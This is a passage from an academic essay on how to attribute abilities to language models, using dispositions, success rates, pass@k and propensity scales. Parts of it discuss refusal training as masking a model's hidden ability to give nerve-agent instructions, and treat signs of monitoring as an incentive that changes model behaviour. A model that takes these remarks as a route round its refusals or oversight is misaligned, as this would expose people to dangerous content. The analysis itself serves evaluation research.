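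Mayr and Vetter, in *Adaptive abilities*, suggest that abilities are distinctive because agents exercise them adaptively, which puts the agent in control. A good darts player adjusts her throw when she gets a heavier dart, but someone drawing from a face-down pack can't adjust anything to make the card red. A language model that changes its answer correctly when the numbers in a problem change shows at least a simple form of adaptation. The appeal to adaptation may be the best reply available to Vetter, but it no longer explains ability by potentiality alone. She has also said that dropping the stimulus gives no better framework for treating abilities as dispositions.

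### A refusal habit as a mask

Suppose a filter catches every reply in which a model explains how to make a nerve agent. On the dispositional view, the model still has the ability to give that explanation, just as a glass packed in a protective box is still fragile. This holds even though the filter is perfect, and we can say so without settling what the model would do if it tried.

Refusal training is harder to classify because there is no packing to remove. The habit of refusing is in the same weights as the knowledge of chemistry. If the habit is a mask, then something inside an object can mask one of the object's own dispositions. Many philosophers, including Sungho Choi, have thought this impossible. They usually argue that an object lacks a disposition if something in the object itself would prevent the response. Toughened glass, for example, is less fragile than ordinary glass, rather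 than just as fragile but masked. By this reasoning, a model that reliably refuses to explain nerve agents has lost the ability to explain them.

Ashwell (2010) argues that anyone who accepts finks and masks should accept internal ones, and so should anyone who thinks that standard dispositions such as fragility are intrinsic to their bearers. She adds that if those dispositions aren't intrinsic, the main argument against internal finks and masks fails. Johansen (2025), in *Having a Disposition and Making a Contribution*, proposes that to have a disposition is to exert a certain kind of influence. An object can do this even if another of its properties prevents the result, so his theory allows for internal finks and masks.

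Ordinary examples also suggest that masks can be internal. Vetter and Jaster say that a drunk gymnast keeps her ability to do a handstand. The alcohol is inside her but outside the mechanism responsible for handstands, and they suggest that this is enough for it to mask the ability without removing it. The same seems true of software. An engineer could build the output filter as a small neural network and then merge it with the language model into a single file. It would be strange if the merge removed an ability that the filter had only been hiding.

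Internal masks need some limit, though, or we could say that a steel spoon is fragile but its toughness masks this. On Johansen's theory, we can deny that the spoon is fragile if nothing in it pushes towards shattering. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, instead require that anything with a disposition show it under some conditions without first being changed. Something that always blocked its own disposition, which they call an autofink, wouldn't have the disposition at all.

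Most models with refusal training pass Barack and Jaegle's test, because some prompt would get them to answer without any change to their weights. A model that refused under every possible prompt would fail it. Under Johansen's theory, that model could still have the ability, provided its knowledge of chemistry still disposed it to answer and the refusal habit always overrode that disposition. Someone would have to look inside the network to find out whether this was happening.

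### Ability as a curve

Voudouris and colleagues apply the dispositional view directly to AI systems, and their account does not refer to trying. Following earlier philosophers, they say that any serious account of dispositions has three commitments. First, a disposition has a causal basis, meaning that properties of the system and its context together cause the behaviour. Second, a disposition comes in degrees. Third, different systems can be compared with respect to a disposition even if nobody has tested them in identical contexts. For multiplication, the causal basis would be the network's weights and architecture together with features of the problem, such as its length.

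They represent a disposition by a function:

$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

Here v stands for the behaviour of interest, such as giving the correct product. π stands for the properties of the context that affect it, such as the number of digits, and θ for the properties of the system that interact with them. The function gives the probability of the behaviour for each combination of π and θ. To measure a disposition, a tester keeps the system the same, changes π step by step, and records how the probability changes. An engineer might similarly record how often a type of glass breaks at each level of force. The result is a curve, or a surface if π has several dimensions.

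Voudouris and colleagues also use the function to separate capabilities from propensities. A disposition is a capability if the relevant features of the context are demands, which make the task harder, and a propensity if they are incentives, which make the system more or less inclined to act. In a request for help with a cyberattack, the number of weaknesses the attacker has to chain together is a demand. Whether the user claims to have a good reason is an incentive, and so is any sign that someone is monitoring the conversation. A system may have a high capability and a low propensity, or the reverse.

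One change to a prompt may affect both how willing a model is to do a task and how hard the task is. A long, moving story about why the user needs help may make the model more willing, but it also gives the model more irrelevant text to deal with. A careful tester would compare it with an equally long story that gave no reason to help.

A single benchmark score can't represent such a function. Voudouris and colleagues compare it to measuring the temperature of tea without a theory of heat. Someone dips a collection of objects into a cup and notes which ones react. The liquid in some glass tubes passes a mark, a piece of chocolate melts, a person flinches. Five of the eight indicators react, so the tea has a temperature of "62.5%". The number goes up with the heat of the tea, but it would change with a different collection of objects, and it can't be used to predict what a hotter cup would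 do. A score of 62.5% on a set of mathematics problems has the same defects if nobody knows what makes the problems hard.

Many researchers have turned to item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the probability that system j answers question i correctly is

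$$p_{ij}=\frac{e^{\theta_j-b_i}}{1+e^{\theta_j-b_i}}$$

where θ<sub>j</sub> is the system's ability and b<sub>i</sub> the question's difficulty. If the two are equal, the probability is one half. Voudouris and colleagues have no quarrel with the formula, but they object to estimating both quantities from nothing more than a table of right and wrong answers. A question then counts as difficult because systems fail it, which doesn't explain why they fail or show how to write another question that is equally difficult. Two questions with the same estimated difficulty may require quite different skills. The estimates can also shift when someone adds a stronger system to the table, although a system's ability doesn't depend on which others took the test.

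They accept that item response theory works well when a theory predicts difficulty in advance. Psychologists who study working memory can predict, for example, that people will find a list harder to recall if the distractors are the same items in a different order.

### Two models with the same score

Two more invented models, C and D, show how much information an average can leave out. Both take a test with the same number of multiplication problems at each of five lengths.

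| Digits in each number | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100% | 70% |
| 4 | 100% | 65% |
| 6 | 90% | 60% |
| 8 | 10% | 55% |
| 10 | 0% | 50% |
| Average | 60% | 60% |

A benchmark would give models C and D the same score. The Rasch model would also rate them equally, because when every system answers the same questions, its estimate of ability depends only on how many each gets right. Yet a shopkeeper with four-digit prices should choose C, and someone with ten-digit numbers who can check the answers should choose D. C would have won by 100% to 67.5% if the test had contained only the two shortest lengths, and D by 52.5% to 5% if it had contained only the two longest.

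Voudouris and colleagues propose four steps for measuring a disposition, and the comparison of C and D can follow them:

1. Define the system under test. Here it could be the weights of each model with a fixed prompt and sampler, and no calculator.
2. Form a hypothesis about which features of the context affect success. Digit length is one candidate, and the number of carries is another.
3. Measure those features independently of how any system performs. Anyone can count digits before the test begins.
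4. Vary the features systematically, repeat each test enough times to allow for chance, and estimate how the probability of success depends on them.

Counting digits is easy, but nobody yet has a comparable measure of what makes a proof or a cyberattack difficult for a language model. Voudouris and colleagues acknowledge this and compare AI evaluation today with early work on thermometers, which made progress even though the theories of heat behind it were wrong.

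This approach, they argue, would let evaluators predict performance on tasks that nobody can safely test. Engineers estimate the strength of a material without pulling it apart, and evaluators might similarly use harmless tasks with the same structure to estimate a model's ability to design a weapon. Model C shows how such a prediction can fail. A tester who had stopped at six digits would have seen scores of 100%, 100% and 90% and might well have predicted about 80% at eight digits, where C gets 10%. An extrapolation is only as good as the reasons for thinking that the same process continues to operate, and the curve alone doesn't provide them.

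### Measuring what a model is inclined to do

With a capability, more is usually better, but too much or too little of a propensity can lead to a bad decision. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, illustrate this with a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average, these are worth $10, $15 and $5. A reckless person takes the chance of $500 and an overcautious one takes the certain $10, so only someone with a moderate attitude to risk picks the best option.

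They model this with a curve shaped like a hill:

$$P(\text{success})=A\,\sigma\big(a(\theta-b_l)\big)\,\sigma\big(a(b_u-\theta)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the strength of the system's propensity, and b<sub>l</sub> and b<sub>u</sub> are the lower and upper limits of the band that suits the question. The number a sets how steeply success falls at the limits, and A scales the curve so that it reaches 1 in the middle. The band can be wide or narrow, depending on the question. Suppose a model likes red and has to choose the pot with more money. If the red pot holds $100 and the blue one $101, a slight preference for red is enough to cause a mistake, but if the blue pot holds $200, only a strong preference would cause one. When the upper limit goes to infinity, so that a stronger propensity never lowers the chance of success, the formula becomes a standard formula for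 capabilities.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested twelve models for four propensities: preferring red to blue, avoiding risk, extraversion, and answering questions beyond one's knowledge. For each propensity, they wrote a scale from −3 to +3 and about 250 easy multiple-choice questions, so that mistakes would reflect inclination more than lack of skill. GPT-4.1 used the scale to assign a band to each question. They then ran each model with no system prompt and with seven prompts that pushed it towards different points on the scale, and estimated θ from its answers.

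The models mostly changed their behavior as instructed. The correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9 in 37 of the 48 combinations of model and propensity. Extraversion was the exception, as only four of the twelve models reached 0.9 and one was as low as 0.12. Without any system prompt, Llama 3.2 was strongly inclined to take risks, at −2.79 on the scale.

They also asked whether propensities help to predict success on ordinary tests not designed to measure them, including questions from the SAT and a civil service examination. They trained a statistical predictor on five such tests and used it to predict which questions each model would get right on a sixth. The predictor did better for ten of the twelve models when it had information about propensities as well as 18 kinds of cognitive demand. Its chance of ranking a random success above a random failure rose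 by 0.019 on average, which is small but unlikely to be luck (p = 0.0068). When the predictor had already seen questions from the same tests, the gain was only 0.0015 and could easily have been chance.

This is modest evidence that propensities carry over from one kind of task to another, as dispositions should. It is less clear what has the disposition. If one sentence in a system prompt can move a model from one end of the scale to the other, the measured level is a property of the model and prompt together. How far the model's behaviour shifts in response to such sentences is a different, more stable property, and it belongs to the weights.

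Assigning the bands is also difficult. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to 28 propensities, with 8,376 questions that GPT-4o wrote to fit particular bands. A second model, GPT-5.1, judged each question's band without seeing the intended one. Its answer matched exactly for 30.5% of the questions and was within one level at both ends of the band for 83.2%. That may be good enough for a rough profile of a model, but the scale has only seven levels, so bands that are often off by one level do not allow precise measurement.

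### Whether the curve explains anything

Someone who says that a model multiplies correctly because it has a disposition to might only be renaming what they were asked to explain. Molière mocks this mistake in a play where a student doctor says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue".

Voudouris and colleagues reply that attributing a disposition involves a claim about causes. If success falls when a tester adds digits and changes nothing else, then length affects success. This explains why the model got a particular long product wrong, even if we don't know how the network multiplies. Barack and Jaegle add a reason not to identify an ability with a mechanism, which is that people's brains differ, sometimes dramatically, without a matching difference in intelligence.

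Friedman and Duede (2026) argue in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* that research on a model's internals has to begin with behaviour in varied settings. They borrow an example from the neuroscientist John Krakauer and his colleagues, who doubted that anyone would discover flight by studying a single ostrich feather. Another example is research on fish that sense their surroundings with electric fields. By applying electrical signals to the whole fish, researchers had worked out how these fish avoid jamming one another's signals. They later watched the fish hunting and realised that prey produce much narrower signals. When they applied narrow signals, they found a filtering mechanism that they would otherwise have missed.

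Friedman and Duede mainly ask whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions, but the point applies to abilities too. A researcher looking for a model's multiplication circuit needs to know which problems the model gets right, because those are the results the circuit is meant to explain. It doesn't follow that behaviour is all we need, and Friedman and Duede don't claim that it is. For Chomsky, a curve like model C's would only be evidence about what produces it. As with DeepSeek-R1, both a general method and a patchwork would fit the curve, but letting the model write out a little more working might help only if it has a general method.

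A response curve explains a model's individual successes and failures, much as a glass's fragility explains why a stone broke it but not the mug beside it. Physicists can in turn explain fragility by how cracks spread through glass. The curve doesn't explain its own shape, which has to be explained by what happens inside the network.

### Model A

On the dispositional view, model A's two success rates, 2% for a bare answer and 40% with written steps, are part of one pattern of how its success varies with conditions. That pattern also includes how success depends on the length of the numbers. Model A has a strong ability to multiply short numbers if the 40% averages nearly perfect scores up to four digits with scores near zero above six. If it gets about 40% at every length, it has a weaker ability that covers more problems.

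The request for a bare answer looks like a mask. Whatever produces correct written steps is still in model A's weights, but the instruction keeps the model from using it, so the engineer is right that the app hides an ability the model has. The request also makes the task harder, because the model has to find the product without writing anything down. The model's 2% score is therefore a fair measure of a different ability, multiplying without written steps, which it barely has.

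Asking whether we should say that model A "can multiply" without qualification is like asking whether a thick tumbler is fragile. The tumbler breaks more easily than a paving slab and less easily than a wine glass. Someone packing it for a long journey may reasonably call it fragile and someone putting it on a shelf may not, even if they agree on how much force would break it.

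## How often must a model succeed? Ability in a system that samples its answers

If "can multiply" works like "fragile", it is a matter of degree, and people apply the term when a model's success rate is above some threshold. Model A gets 2% of products right when it writes only the answer and 40% when it writes out the steps. Whether either rate is enough depends on the threshold, and philosophers disagree about what sets it and whether there is one.

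### A high enough share of successes

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, builds the success rate into the definition of ability. On her success view, a person S is able to do A if and only if S does A in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant situations in which S intends to:

$$S \text{ can } A \iff \frac{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to } A \text{ and does}}{\text{relevant situations in which } S \text{ intends to } A}\ \text{ is high enough}$$

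On Jaster's view, one success is rarely enough for an ability, whereas it would be enough on the simplest possibility view. Unlike the classical conditional view, hers gives no special weight to the situation most like the actual one. Jaster took the idea of a proportion from David Manley and Ryan Wasserman's work on dispositions. On their account, a glass is fragile if it would break in a suitable proportion of the cases in which something strikes it.

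The proportion has to include only situations in which the person intends the act. An earlier draft of Mandelkern's paper on chance and control describes Sylvia, a professor giving a talk. She is able to take off her shoes and leave the room, though she is extremely unlikely to do so.

A language model may have no intentions, but Jaster extends her view to abilities that people don't exercise on purpose, such as digesting food or reading a street sign without meaning to. In those cases, the intention is replaced by some other trigger that makes the response count as a success. For a model, the trigger can be the request, since writing "57" is a success if someone has asked for 23 + 34. We then don't need to find anything like trying in the model, but a request can still come in a prompt that contains the answer, so we have to exclude such prompts from the relevant situations.

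Jaster distinguishes this success rate from a track record, which is the share of a person's actual attempts that succeeded. A track record is only evidence of the rate. With a language model, the weights, the prompt and the sampler determine the rate exactly, but a tester normally sees only a track record. If model A's rate on each problem is 2%, a tester who draws 100 answers has a 13% chance of seeing no correct ones. Two correct answers in 100 are compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 7%.

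How high the success rate must be depends on the conversation. Jaster compares "able" with "tall". Lasse is tall compared with his friends from kindergarten, but not when he is trying to reach the window sill. Similarly, someone who has driven once or twice would be right to say she can drive if a car needs moving to another space in an empty car park, but also right to say she can't if the car has to cross a crowded city.

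With language models, the threshold should depend largely on how much harm a wrong answer does and how easily someone can spot it. A model that writes computer-checked proofs is useful even if only 2% of them are right, because the checker rejects the rest. A model that recommends drug doses might be right 98% of the time and still not be good enough.

People also judge an ability by how well someone does a thing, as well as how often. We rate an archer by how often she hits the target, but we rate a weather forecaster by how precise his forecasts are as well as how often they are right. Jaster represents quality by giving each performance a score between 0 and 1. The context determines which scores matter. We may judge a pianist by her best performance and an emergency doctor by how few patients die, which is closer to judging by the worst. For a fund manager, the average usually matters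 most, since someone who occasionally makes a fortune but otherwise loses heavily isn't good at the job. People who ask a model for a hundred poems and keep one are judging it by its best output, while someone checking a medical chatbot for dangerous advice should focus on its worst answers.

### Whether ability needs control

Mandelkern thinks a threshold is a mistake, at least for claims about what someone can do on a particular occasion. He argues that if ability required a good rate of success, we would be certain that Susie won't be able to hit the bullseye at three o'clock, but we give a 0.1% chance that she will be able to.

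One might suspect that people hear the question "Can she?" as "Will she?" Mandelkern separates the two with Ginger, a basketball player who makes 10% of her free throws and has a 20% chance of being the one the coach picks to take the next one. The chance that Ginger will make a free throw is 2%, but the chance that she can make it is still 10%. His informants report the same difference in Hindi and French, whose grammar distinguishes the two questions more clearly in the past tense. In such cases, the chance that someone is able to do a thing equals their chance of success if they try:

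$$P(S \text{ can } A)=P(S \text{ does } A\mid S \text{ tries to } A)$$

Mandelkern treats this as a default with exceptions, such as the healthy man who can breathe normally but wouldn't if he tried. He also uses these judgements to answer Kenny's argument about the face-down pack. On Mandelkern's view, "She can draw a red card" and "She can draw a black card" each have a 50% chance of being true, and we don't assert either because we don't know which is true.

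Defenders of control can reply that "can" has more than one sense, as Schwarz does about the man who doesn't know the digits of π. In a similar example, Maisy doesn't know the combination of a safe. She can open it in the weak sense that she is able to dial the right number, but not in the stronger sense, which requires control. Schwarz thinks this control consists in knowledge, and that the stronger sense matters when we ask what people ought to do. If opening the safe would prevent a tragedy, Maisy still has no obligation to open it, even if the first combination she tried would have happened to be right.

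Mandelkern argues against a separate sense of "able" that requires control. If there were one, it should be natural to say, "There's no chance that Susie will be able to hit the bullseye, but she might hit it." He can't find a reading on which that makes sense, and Schwarz agrees that it sounds odd to say that someone is unable to do what they then do. Mandelkern may well be right about the English word, but Schwarz has identified a distinction that matters whatever we call it. Maisy's employer would be foolish to rely on her to open the safe, and much the same is true of someone who relies on model A for a single product.

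### A hundred draws and the chance of a lucky guess

Someone who can't rely on one answer from a model can ask for many. If each sample has a probability p of being correct and the samples are independent, the probability that all k of them are wrong is (1 − p)<sup>k</sup>. The probability that at least one is right, which researchers call pass@k, is therefore

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-p)^k$$

If model A's bare answers to a problem are right 2% of the time, pass@k is 18% for 10 samples, about 87% for 100 and 99% for 256.

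Testers don't know p, so they draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and work out what share of all possible groups of k samples would include at least one of these:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

With 2 correct answers among 100, the formula gives 19% for groups of ten. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies it to 256 samples per problem. The paper recommends reporting results for several values of k, because success rates on one try and on many tries can move in opposite directions.

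A high pass@k helps only someone who can recognise the right answer. An attacker who can run a hundred candidate programs against a target will find the one that works, but a poisoner with a hundred recipes, two of them correct, gains little without a way to test them.

Researchers disagree about what pass@k measures. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* (2026) treats it as a test of whether any of the model's possible outputs contains a correct line of reasoning, which is close to the simplest form of the possibility view. *Transformation-Augmented GRPO for Enhancing Exploration in Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a very large k gives flawed reasoning more chances to reach the correct answer by chance, and recommends values between 2 and 32.

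Even 32 attempts are far too many for some questions. On yes-or-no questions, a coin flip is right half the time, so its pass@10 is 1 − 0.5<sup>10</sup>, or 99.9%. With 30 possible answers, a hundred blind guesses will include the right one 97% of the time. But a blind guess at the product of two five-digit numbers has a one in ten billion chance of being right, so even 256 guesses have only about one chance in 40 million. We therefore can't interpret a pass@k score without knowing how well guessing would do.

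Random digits are also too weak a comparison for multiplication. The product of two two-digit numbers usually has four digits. A guesser could get the last digit by multiplying the last digits of the two numbers, and could usually get the first by rounding. Guessing the other two would succeed about 1% of the time. Model A's 2% would be barely better than this if its test consisted of such problems, but it would be remarkable if the test used five-digit numbers.

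The chance rate also limits how far context can lower Jaster's threshold. Flipping a coin to answer yes-or-no questions succeeds more often than model A does at multiplication, even when model A writes out its steps, but there is no context in which this gives the coin an ability to answer questions.

### The same average, spread differently

The figure of 87% also assumes that model A has a 2% chance of solving each problem. If it instead always solved 2% of the problems and never solved the rest, its average and its pass@100 would both be 2%. For a given average, differences between problems in the chance of success always lower pass@k, because extra samples add little on problems that the model solves almost always or almost never.

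Real models fall somewhere in between. If every problem had a 2% success rate, the share still unsolved would halve with about every 34 additional samples. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) shows that progress is much slower if enough problems have success rates close to zero, because the unsolved share then falls as a power of k, the number of samples. If the share is proportional to 1/√k, halving it takes four times as many samples, so a tester who had drawn 100 would need 400 in total, and 1,600 to halve it again.

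*Beyond Pass@k* (Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues, 2025) illustrates why this spread matters with two imaginary models, here called E and F. Model E is right half the time on every problem, while model F is always right on half the problems and always wrong on the others.

| Measure | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| Average success on one sample | 50% | 50% |
| At least one success in ten samples | 99.9% | 50% |
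| Problems solved at least 20% of the time | 100% | 50% |
| Problems solved at least 80% of the time | 0% | 50% |

On the possibility view, E is more able if one possible success is enough, because E can solve every problem and F can solve only half of them. If the view requires success at least 80% of the time, F is more able, because E solves no problem that reliably. On Jaster's view, E and F are equally able at solving problems from this set in general, because they have the same overall success rate, but the view can still distinguish between them on individual problems.

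On the conditional view, the ranking depends on whether each model tried the problems it failed. If E attempts every problem and F never attempts the ones it fails, F is more able because it succeeds whenever it tries. If both always try, they tie. The dispositional view describes each model by a curve instead of ranking them. E's curve is flat, and F's drops from 100% to zero, provided we can find the feature that separates the problems F solves from those it doesn't. Someone looking for competence might suspect that E has a general method but often makes mistakes in applying it, while F has a reliable method that covers only half the problems.

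All of this assumes that neither model is guessing. If the questions have yes-or-no answers, E could be answering at random, and F could be answering "yes" every time.

Dragoi and colleagues propose reporting the share of problems that a model solves at least a stated fraction of the time, as in the last two rows of the table. They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small language model, on five kinds of mathematics problem. It solved 14.94% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, but only 1.10% at least four-fifths of the time. A version trained further with KL-Cov, a reinforcement learning method, solved 33.58% and 23.34% at those two thresholds.

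Two of their other trained versions differ in the same way as E and F, though less starkly. The two have nearly equal averages, 17.86% for the version trained with a method called GRPO and 18.00% for the one trained with GSPO. The GRPO version solved 22.66% of the problems at least a fifth of the time, compared with 20.26% for the GSPO version. But the GSPO version solved 15.36% of them at least four-fifths of the time, compared with 11.98% for the GRPO version.

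They also show how pass@k relates to their measure. If G(t) is the share of problems with a success rate of at least t, then

$$\text{pass@}k=\int_0^1 k(1-t)^{k-1}\,G(t)\,dt$$

So pass@k is a weighted average of G(t) over all thresholds. When k is 1, every threshold counts equally. When k is 100, thresholds below 5% receive 99.4% of the weight, so pass@100 measures almost entirely whether the model ever succeeds. On a set of probability problems with only 30 different answers, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct reached a pass@k of 100% with 8,192 samples, as blind guessing would have done.

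Requiring a minimum success rate on each problem is an improvement because random guessing quickly fails as the minimum rises. But a model that always answers "yes" still passes every question where "yes" is correct, however high the minimum. Testers therefore still need to compare the model's score with the score of the best constant answer.

### One draw or the whole distribution

Only a model that samples at random can be like E. With greedy decoding, a model gives the same answer each time, so its success rate on each problem is either 0% or 100%, and further samples give no new information.

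Reducing the randomness in sampling can make the right answer more or less likely. Suppose an answer is a single token and the right one has a probability of 40% at temperature 1. If six wrong answers have 10% each, lowering the temperature to 0.5 raises the right answer's probability to 73%, and greedy decoding always picks it. If a single wrong answer has the other 60%, the same change lowers the right answer's probability to 31%, and greedy decoding never picks it.

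The difference between sampling and greedy decoding can be very large in long answers. If each digit of a ten-digit product has a 60% chance of being right, sampling produces the whole product only 0.6% of the time, but greedy decoding could produce it every time. Sampling can also do better than greedy decoding, as it did for Tsilivis and colleagues' small networks, which succeeded only when they sampled.

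Sampling settings can also make an answer impossible to produce. *Get Hint-Augmented GRPO Done Right Through Activation Steering* used a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.95, which limits sampling to the smallest set of most likely tokens that together have at least 95% of the probability. If the right answer were a single token with a probability of 2%, and one wrong token had the other 98%, this top-p setting would discard the right answer, and pass@k would be zero for any k.

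Once we have fixed the sampler, we can ask about its next draw or about the whole distribution of answers. In a blog post, *Ability, control, and chance* (2021), Schwarz imagines a machine that fires a dart when Bob presses a button. The dart's direction looks random but depends on the machine's internal state, and the current state would produce a bullseye. Schwarz thinks that Bob can hit the bullseye by pressing the button. An ordinary sampler works the same way, because its seed determines the answer. If the next seed would give the right product, then on Schwarz's view model A can give it on the next draw. Since we don't know the seed, we can only say, as Mandelkern would, that there is a 2% chance that it can.

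A user of model A is in the same position as Lizzie with her hundred buttons. The user can choose any seed, and one of them almost certainly gives the right product, but the user doesn't know which.

Schwarz is less sure about machines whose outcomes are truly random. He asks whether a program that prints random symbols can translate *War and Peace*, since it might happen to print a translation. His theory implies that it can, and he worries that this is wrong. "Oddly, the probabilities seem to matter," he writes. He considers excluding remarkable coincidences, but then the program would be able to print any particular string of gibberish but unable to print the translation, even though both are equally unlikely.

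The puzzle is much less troubling if we ask about the distribution, as people usually do when they ask what a model can do. A general ability depends on how often a system succeeds, so probabilities matter. Mandelkern's argument doesn't count against this because it concerns particular occasions, and in the earlier draft of his paper he grants that general abilities very plausibly involve control. He and Jaster can therefore both accept model A's 2%, Mandelkern as the chance that the model will be able to give the right product on the next draw, and Jaster as a measure of how much of the general ability the model has.

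### Whether a steady 2% is an ability

A fair die has a stable one-in-six chance of landing on six, and that chance depends on its shape and balance. So it has a disposition of a sort, but we wouldn't say the die is good at rolling sixes. Model A's 2% is just as stable and depends on its weights, so it too reflects at least a weak disposition. To count as an ability to multiply, it also has to depend on the question in the right way.

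We can check this by asking model A many times for 47 × 68, then many times for 47 × 69, and comparing how often it writes "3,196", which is the correct answer only to the first. The random program UNIFORM would write it equally often in both cases, and so would a model that always gave the same answer. If model A writes it 2% of the time for 47 × 68 and almost never for 47 × 69, the numbers in the question are affecting its answer. Unlike a test that compares single answers, this one doesn't require us to discard the model's mistakes.

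The comparison doesn't rule out that model A works out only the first and last digits and guesses the rest. To test this, we can compare how often it answers 47 × 68 with "3,196" and with each wrong answer that also begins with 3 and ends with 6, such as "3,126" or "3,156". If "3,196" is no more common than the others, the model is guessing the middle digits. If "3,196" is clearly more common, the model has a weak ability to multiply without writing out the steps. A shopkeeper who needs one correct total shouldn't rely on it, but someone who can check a hundred answers might find it adequate.

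## Telling a blocked ability from a missing one

When prompted for only the answer, model A gets 98 out of 100 products wrong. We know it can do much better only because somebody also prompted it for the steps. A tester who had never asked for the steps would have seen the same 98 failures and couldn't have known whether the prompt was blocking the ability or the model lacked it.

Psychologists face this problem with children. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a 2026 textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, gives the example of a child who fails a test about other people's beliefs because she doesn't understand the wording of the question. In 2020 the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued that comparisons between people and machines should separate competence from performance. These comparisons can also be uneven, because people often get instructions, practice trials and attention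 checks, while the model gets only the question. *Five points to check when comparing visual perception in humans and machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) adds that researchers' human point of view can distort how they interpret a machine's results.

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "auxiliary factors" for anything that lowers a score but isn't part of the ability being tested. They describe three kinds in language models: irrelevant demands of the test, limits on how much the model can compute before it answers, and interference from other mechanisms in the network.

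### Demands of the test

A test can be hard without making irrelevant demands. Hu and Frank (2024), in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, explain the difference with arithmetic. Larger numbers make a sum harder, while turning the sum into a story adds an irrelevant demand, because the model must also understand the story.

Hu and Frank tested whether such demands hurt weaker models more, as they seem to hurt younger children more. They used 13 base models with between 1 billion and 70 billion weights. One task used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the demanding version, a prompt showed both sentences and asked which was more grammatical, 1 or 2. In the other version, the researchers asked no question and compared the probabilities that the model gave to the two sentences. Models generally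 did better without the question. When they had to answer it, the Pythia and OLMo models did little better than chance.

The gap between the two versions tended to shrink as models got larger. This trend was statistically significant for grammar (p = 0.046), for predicting the last word of a passage (p = 0.005) and for completing patterns of digits (p = 0.009). For the last two tasks, Hu and Frank also tested one model at ten points during its training. The model succeeded earlier on the less demanding version, so someone who relied on the demanding one would have concluded that the ability arrived later than it did.

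Their remaining task shows that making a test less demanding can let models pass without the ability being tested. It used trick questions such as this one: a chair and a coat together cost $13, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat, so how much is the coat? Many people say $3, but the answer is $1.50. In the less demanding version, a model passed if it gave the correct answer a higher probability than the tempting one. Small models passed by a slight margin, but they gave much higher probabilities to other, wrong answers. They could pass without solving the problem because comparing only two answers removed most of the problem as well as the extra demand.

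These were base models from 2024 and earlier. Leading models have since become good at answering explicit questions about language. GPT-5, for example, did well on such questions about Amouyal and colleagues' nested sentences.

Tests often also require the test-taker to work out what the tester wants. In 2022 Yair Lakretz and colleagues reported that people beat language models at choosing the right verb in nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen objected in 2023 that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the test sentences. He repeated the test with a few examples in the prompt. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the models then did as well as the people or better, even on more deeply nested sentences than the people had seen.

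The examples might have taught the models something about nested sentences. But the people had practised too, so Lakretz's comparison no longer gives us a reason to think that people were better. The comparison doesn't settle whether the models could already handle deep nesting before they saw any examples. Giving them examples with only shallow nesting would be a good way to test this, since those would explain the task without demonstrating the hard cases.

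### Limits on computation

A student may fail to solve a problem in her head but solve it at once with pen and paper. Chain of thought gives a language model something like the paper, and how much the model can write also matters. Millière and Rathkopf cite a 2025 study by Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues, in which a reasoning model did better on hard mathematics and science questions when it could write more before answering.

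Written steps give a model more computation, and they also put intermediate results into words that the model can then read. In 2025, Jonas Geiping and colleagues built a model that can add computation without writing anything down, by repeating part of its internal computation many times before it produces a word. In one test, someone put glow sticks in jars to make lamps and then needed larger jars, and the model had to fill in what was too big. After a few repetitions it rated "jars" more likely, and after more repetitions it rated "glow sticks" more likely. The prompt and weights stayed the same, so the extra computation must have changed the answer. The model's scores on reasoning tests also rose with the number of repetitions.

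A limit on computation is an obstacle to an ability only when the ability doesn't include working within that limit. For example, a driver-assistance system that can recognise a cyclist given ten seconds, but not given half a second, lacks the ability that matters on the road.

### Mechanisms that get in the way

A network may have a sound method for a task and still do badly because something else interferes. Neel Nanda and colleagues found an example in 2022 in small networks that learned to add as on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. As Millière and Rathkopf describe it, such a network memorises the answers to its training examples and also forms a circuit that works for any pair of numbers. It does badly on new problems until further training removes the memorised answers, which continue to affect its output. In 2023 Ziqian Zhong and colleagues reported that even a fully trained network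 of this kind may contain several circuits for the same task, so a cruder one can interfere with a better one.

The researchers found the general circuit by examining the network's internals, which was feasible because the network was tiny and had learned a single operation. Nobody could have inferred the circuit from the network's wrong answers. Researchers are far from having an equally complete account of a large language model's internals.

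Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, studied an obstacle that doesn't fit neatly under any of the three headings. Their network drew circles from a description of colour and size. They trained it on large red, large blue and small red circles, and tested whether it could draw a small blue one. After about 8,000 training steps, some of their five runs did this almost perfectly from an ordinary description, while others still failed.

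The researchers then tried two kinds of help on copies of the network saved during training. They either strengthened the network's internal signal for "blue" while it was drawing or exaggerated the description by asking for a stronger blue. With either kind of help, all five runs could draw small blue circles from about step 6,000, but neither kind worked before then. The earlier failures suggest that the help wasn't producing the blue circles by itself, since it should then have worked on the earlier copies too.

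The trouble seems to have been in the part of the network that reads the description. In runs that eventually succeeded, the researchers took the version of that part from the end of training and put it into copies of the network saved earlier. Those copies could then draw small blue circles from an ordinary description, starting at about the same training step where the other kinds of help began to work.

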